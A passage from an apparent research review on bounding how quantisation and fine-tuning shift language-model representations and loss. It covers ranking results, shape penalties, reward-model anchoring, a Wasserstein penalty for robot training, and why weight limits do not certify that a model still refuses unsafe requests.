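Lin and Sun compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with versions quantised to between 2 and 8 bits, on five benchmarks of knowledge, reading and mathematics. For each model and benchmark, they ranked the variants by the bound and by the measured change in cross-entropy. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.875 over the ten combinations, ranging from 0.53 for Qwen on the science questions of ARC to 1.00 for Qwen on the reading test SQuAD. For successive checkpoints of Llama during LoRA fine-tuning on two tasks, the correlation averaged 0.831.

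Two older measures of similarity between representations, CKA and SVCCA, both averaged 0.899 on the quantised models, and the differences from the bound were not statistically significant. Quantised models are fairly easy to rank, because using fewer bits distorts the representations more by almost any measure. Ω alone reached 0.890, so the scale and head terms didn't improve the ranking. The head term can make the ranking worse, since it adds a nearly constant amount to the variants with a quantised head and nothing to the others. In the weakest case, Qwen on ARC, the bound ranked the variants almost perfectly when only those with an unquantised head were compared.

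The bound needs less data than measuring the change in loss directly. A developer who has the right answers could do the latter, because the forward pass that produces z′ also produces the variant's loss. With eight sequences per benchmark, a version of the bound with the best-fitting W had a correlation of 0.932 with the order that the measured changes gave on 512 sequences. Using all 512 sequences for the bound didn't raise this figure. The loss measured on the same eight sequences had a correlation of only 0.795, and it needed 128 sequences to match the bound. Lin and Sun suggest that this is because the bound uses 4,096 numbers per token, while the loss is only one.

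The bound's advantage was smaller on Qwen. Its correlation was 0.827 with either 8 or 512 sequences, while the measured loss's correlation rose from 0.755 with 8 sequences to 0.878 with 32, so direct measurement was already better with 32. Eight sequences also don't give a guarantee for new data, because at 95% confidence the sampling term is 0.96 times the largest possible change in loss on any one sequence, which could be very large.

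### Bounds hundreds of times too large

The table shows some of the results for Llama on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Variant | Ω | Feature term | Head term | Bound | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, GGUF | 0.999 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 0.0002 |
| 8-bit, BitsAndBytes | 0.988 | 56.2 | 0 | 56.2 | 0.027 |
| 4-bit, GGUF | 0.977 | 79.2 | 18.9 | 98.1 | 0.036 |
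| 4-bit, GPTQ | 0.930 | 136.7 | 0 | 136.7 | 0.142 |
| 2-bit, GGUF | 0.775 | 248.2 | 19.6 | 267.7 | 0.366 |

The bound held for every variant in the study, but in this table it is about 700 to 100,000 times the measured change. Switching between two 16-bit number formats changed the loss by 0.0017, whereas the bound was 6.1. For comparison, a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a cross-entropy of 11.8. With the standard Lipschitz constant, the feature terms would be 51 times larger.

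Lin and Sun give two reasons why the bound is loose. First, it assumes the steepest possible slope for every token, although the slope is close to zero wherever the model confidently predicts the right token. Second, it adds up the sizes of the changes, although increases and decreases partly cancel in the actual average. If the first-order effects cancel, the remaining change grows with the square of the drift, which is consistent with the bound being loosest for the variants that drifted least. The direction of the drift probably matters as well. The 2-bit model's representations moved by about 95 on average, but if that movement were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component along the gradient would typically be only 1.5.

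They therefore recommend the bound for ranking and diagnosis, not for estimating the change in risk. For the 2-bit model, scale contributed about 24 to the squared distance and shape about 9,000. Shape dominated in nearly all the quantised models, by a median factor of about 7,700. Scale was more informative in some fine-tuned models. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on a social bias benchmark, it was about half as large as shape.

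The head term is harder to interpret. For 6-bit Qwen on SQuAD, it makes up 77 of the total bound of 104, which Lin and Sun attribute to divergence in the head. But a typical error of 0.14 in each of Qwen's 151,936 scores is enough to produce a term that large. The measured loss changed by only 0.021, compared with 0.012 for an 8-bit variant with an untouched head. A large head term shows that the head has changed, but not that the change did harm.

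### Training with a penalty on shape

Ω is differentiable, so a developer can also use it during fine-tuning. Lin and Sun add λ(1 − Ω) to the training loss, where Ω compares the current representations with those of the base model on 32 fixed sequences. With a frozen head, this penalty limits the larger part of the bound, but only on those sequences.

Llama was fine-tuned on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the change in loss was measured on the five other benchmarks. The average change was 0.843 without a penalty, 0.764 with experience replay and 0.681 with the shape penalty. A later round with three random seeds added other methods, including L2-SP, which penalises movement of the weights away from their starting values, and EWC, which does the same but gives more important weights a larger penalty.

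| Method | Change in loss on other benchmarks | Loss on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.815 | 0.950 |
| Replay | 0.771 | 0.899 |
| L2-SP | 0.763 | 0.901 |
| EWC | 0.751 | 0.905 |
| Shape penalty | 0.680 | 0.872 |
| LoRA on the top 16 layers only | 0.404 | 0.924 |

The comparison with replay is weaker than it sounds, because replay rehearsed the same 32 sequences that the shape penalty used, which came from the new task and not from old ones. Training only the top 16 layers did better than unrestricted fine-tuning on both measures and halved the damage to other benchmarks, so it deserves more credit than Lin and Sun give it. They discount it because it learned the new task less well than the shape-penalised model.

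The penalty didn't always help. When Llama was fine-tuned on the social-bias benchmark instead, the penalty removed about three quarters of the shape mismatch, but the average change in loss on other benchmarks rose from 0.179 to 0.195. On MMLU, the bound fell from 180 to 80 while the measured change rose from 0.35 to 0.50. The penalty made almost no difference on Qwen, where fine-tuning had barely altered the shape.

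In *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar mismatch in quantisation. Most quantisation methods choose each layer's low-bit weights to minimise the average squared distance between its old and new outputs on a set of calibration texts. The team adjusted one layer at a time in a small Llama model with 3-bit weights to reduce this distance further. In 18 of 32 cases, the model's predictions got worse even on the calibration texts. In a larger test with held-out text, they got worse in 413 of 560 cases for one quantisation method and 264 of 560 for another. Reducing drift in a single layer therefore doesn't guarantee a better model, because later layers may amplify the drift that remains.

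Part of the problem is that the layer's inputs on the calibration texts may have only small components in some directions, so large weight errors in those directions barely affect the measured distance. Zhao and colleagues address this by minimising the worst-case distance over a set of input distributions, much like the robust training in the second section. This worst-case distance equals the distance on the calibration texts plus a multiple of the largest squared error in any one direction. In one example, further reducing the distance on the calibration texts alone raised perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) on new text by 0.69%, while the robust version lowered it by 0.32%.

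### Anchoring a reward model

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) penalise the paired distance itself in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They study reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. A small model learns from human preferences, and a larger one then learns from the small model's labels. This setup is a test case for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The larger model often does well on the dataset it learned from but poorly on other preference datasets.

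Their method, Representation Anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained large model. It adds to the training loss a small multiple of the squared distance between the hidden states of the frozen and trained copies, averaged over the tokens of each answer. In PRISM's terms, this penalises differences in scale and shape together. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the large Llama model gained over its small teacher after training on the dataset HelpSteer3.

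| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Anchoring, middle layers | 2.14 | 4.42 | 8.22 |
| Anchoring, last layer | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Across two model families and six datasets, anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other training methods. The weakest of the three penalties tested worked best, so the representations had to be fairly free to move. Anchoring failed in some cases. After training on HelpSteer3 with the penalty, the large Qwen model was 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, whereas it about matched the teacher when trained without the penalty. Changing the penalty's strength or layer didn't solve this.

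The Lipschitz argument explains only part of the benefit. It implies that if the paired distance is small on a dataset, the trained model's loss there stays close to that of the same head on the pretrained representations. But the penalty controls this distance only on the training dataset, and it can't guarantee that a head fitted to one dataset's preferences suits another's. Le and colleagues found that most of the remaining shortfall on other datasets persisted even when the large model learned from the true labels.

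### A Wasserstein penalty without pairs

Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, compares distributions instead of pairs. The aim is to teach a vision-language model to control a robot without it forgetting how to answer questions about images. Before training, the method records the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate in each layer on 3,000 image questions. During training, it compares these with the same statistics on each batch of robot data. For each layer with d coordinates, the penalty is

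(‖μ − μ0‖² + ‖σ − σ0‖²)/d.

This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions with independent coordinates, divided by d. If a single coordinate's mean moves from 0 to 0.3 and its standard deviation from 1 to 1.4, the penalty is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

Singh computes the penalty's gradient separately instead of adding the penalty to the training loss. In each layer, the method checks whether the planned update would increase the penalty and, if so, removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with the penalty's gradient. For example, if the task gradient is (3, −1) and the penalty gradient is (0, 1), this leaves (3, 0). On average, the method removed only 0.62% of the squared gradient length.

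After 1,500 training steps, the model answered 60.23% of the questions in the OK-VQA benchmark correctly, compared with 60.15% before training, 57.36% after ordinary fine-tuning and 59.32% after LoRA. Its training loss on robot movements fell about as fast as with ordinary fine-tuning. Singh did not test whether the robot completed its tasks.

This result doesn't come from a bound on the loss. Means and standard deviations don't change when inputs swap representations, so the penalty would miss the sign-flipping encoder. The Wasserstein-2 distance calculated from these statistics can't serve as an upper bound on the distance between the distributions either, because the true distance is at least as large. The comparison also mixes drift with a difference in data, since the recorded statistics come from image questions and the current ones from robot batches. The total penalty stayed between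 712 and 758 throughout training, which suggests that most of it comes from the difference in data. The penalty's gradient may still point in a useful direction, as with the Wasserstein critics in domain adaptation.

### Weight limits and unsafe answers

A developer might hope to use such a bound to argue that a model may still refuse harmful requests if fine-tuning hardly changes its weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) examines what this argument can establish.

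They try to make a released reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, safer. Their method tests random changes to the weights, moves towards those that earn a higher safety reward, and pulls the weights back towards their starting values at every step. If the update direction never has a length above Γ, the weights after T steps are at most

Γ(1 − (1 − αλ)^T)/λ

from where they started, where α is the step size and λ the strength of the pull. With their settings of α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, this is 0.053Γ after 150 steps. Without the pull the limit is 0.075Γ, so the pull lowers it by only about 30%.

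If the share of unsafe answers is a Lipschitz function of the weights, it can change by at most its Lipschitz constant times this distance. There may be no finite constant if the model always picks its most likely next token, because a tiny change in the weights can then switch one token and so change the whole answer. Latif and colleagues want to improve the starting model, but a strict limit would prevent improvement as well as further harm. They estimated neither Γ nor the Lipschitz constant, and they state that the result is "not a safety certificate".

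Earlier research has linked a direction in a model's hidden states to refusals. Likewise, one could show that a limit on the weights preserves this direction only if one knew how strongly the hidden states depend on the weights. Latif and colleagues proposed an experiment to check whether their method preserves the direction, but did not run it.

A limit on the weights also doesn't cover changes in how people use the model. In the same study, turning on Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%, although the weights were the same.
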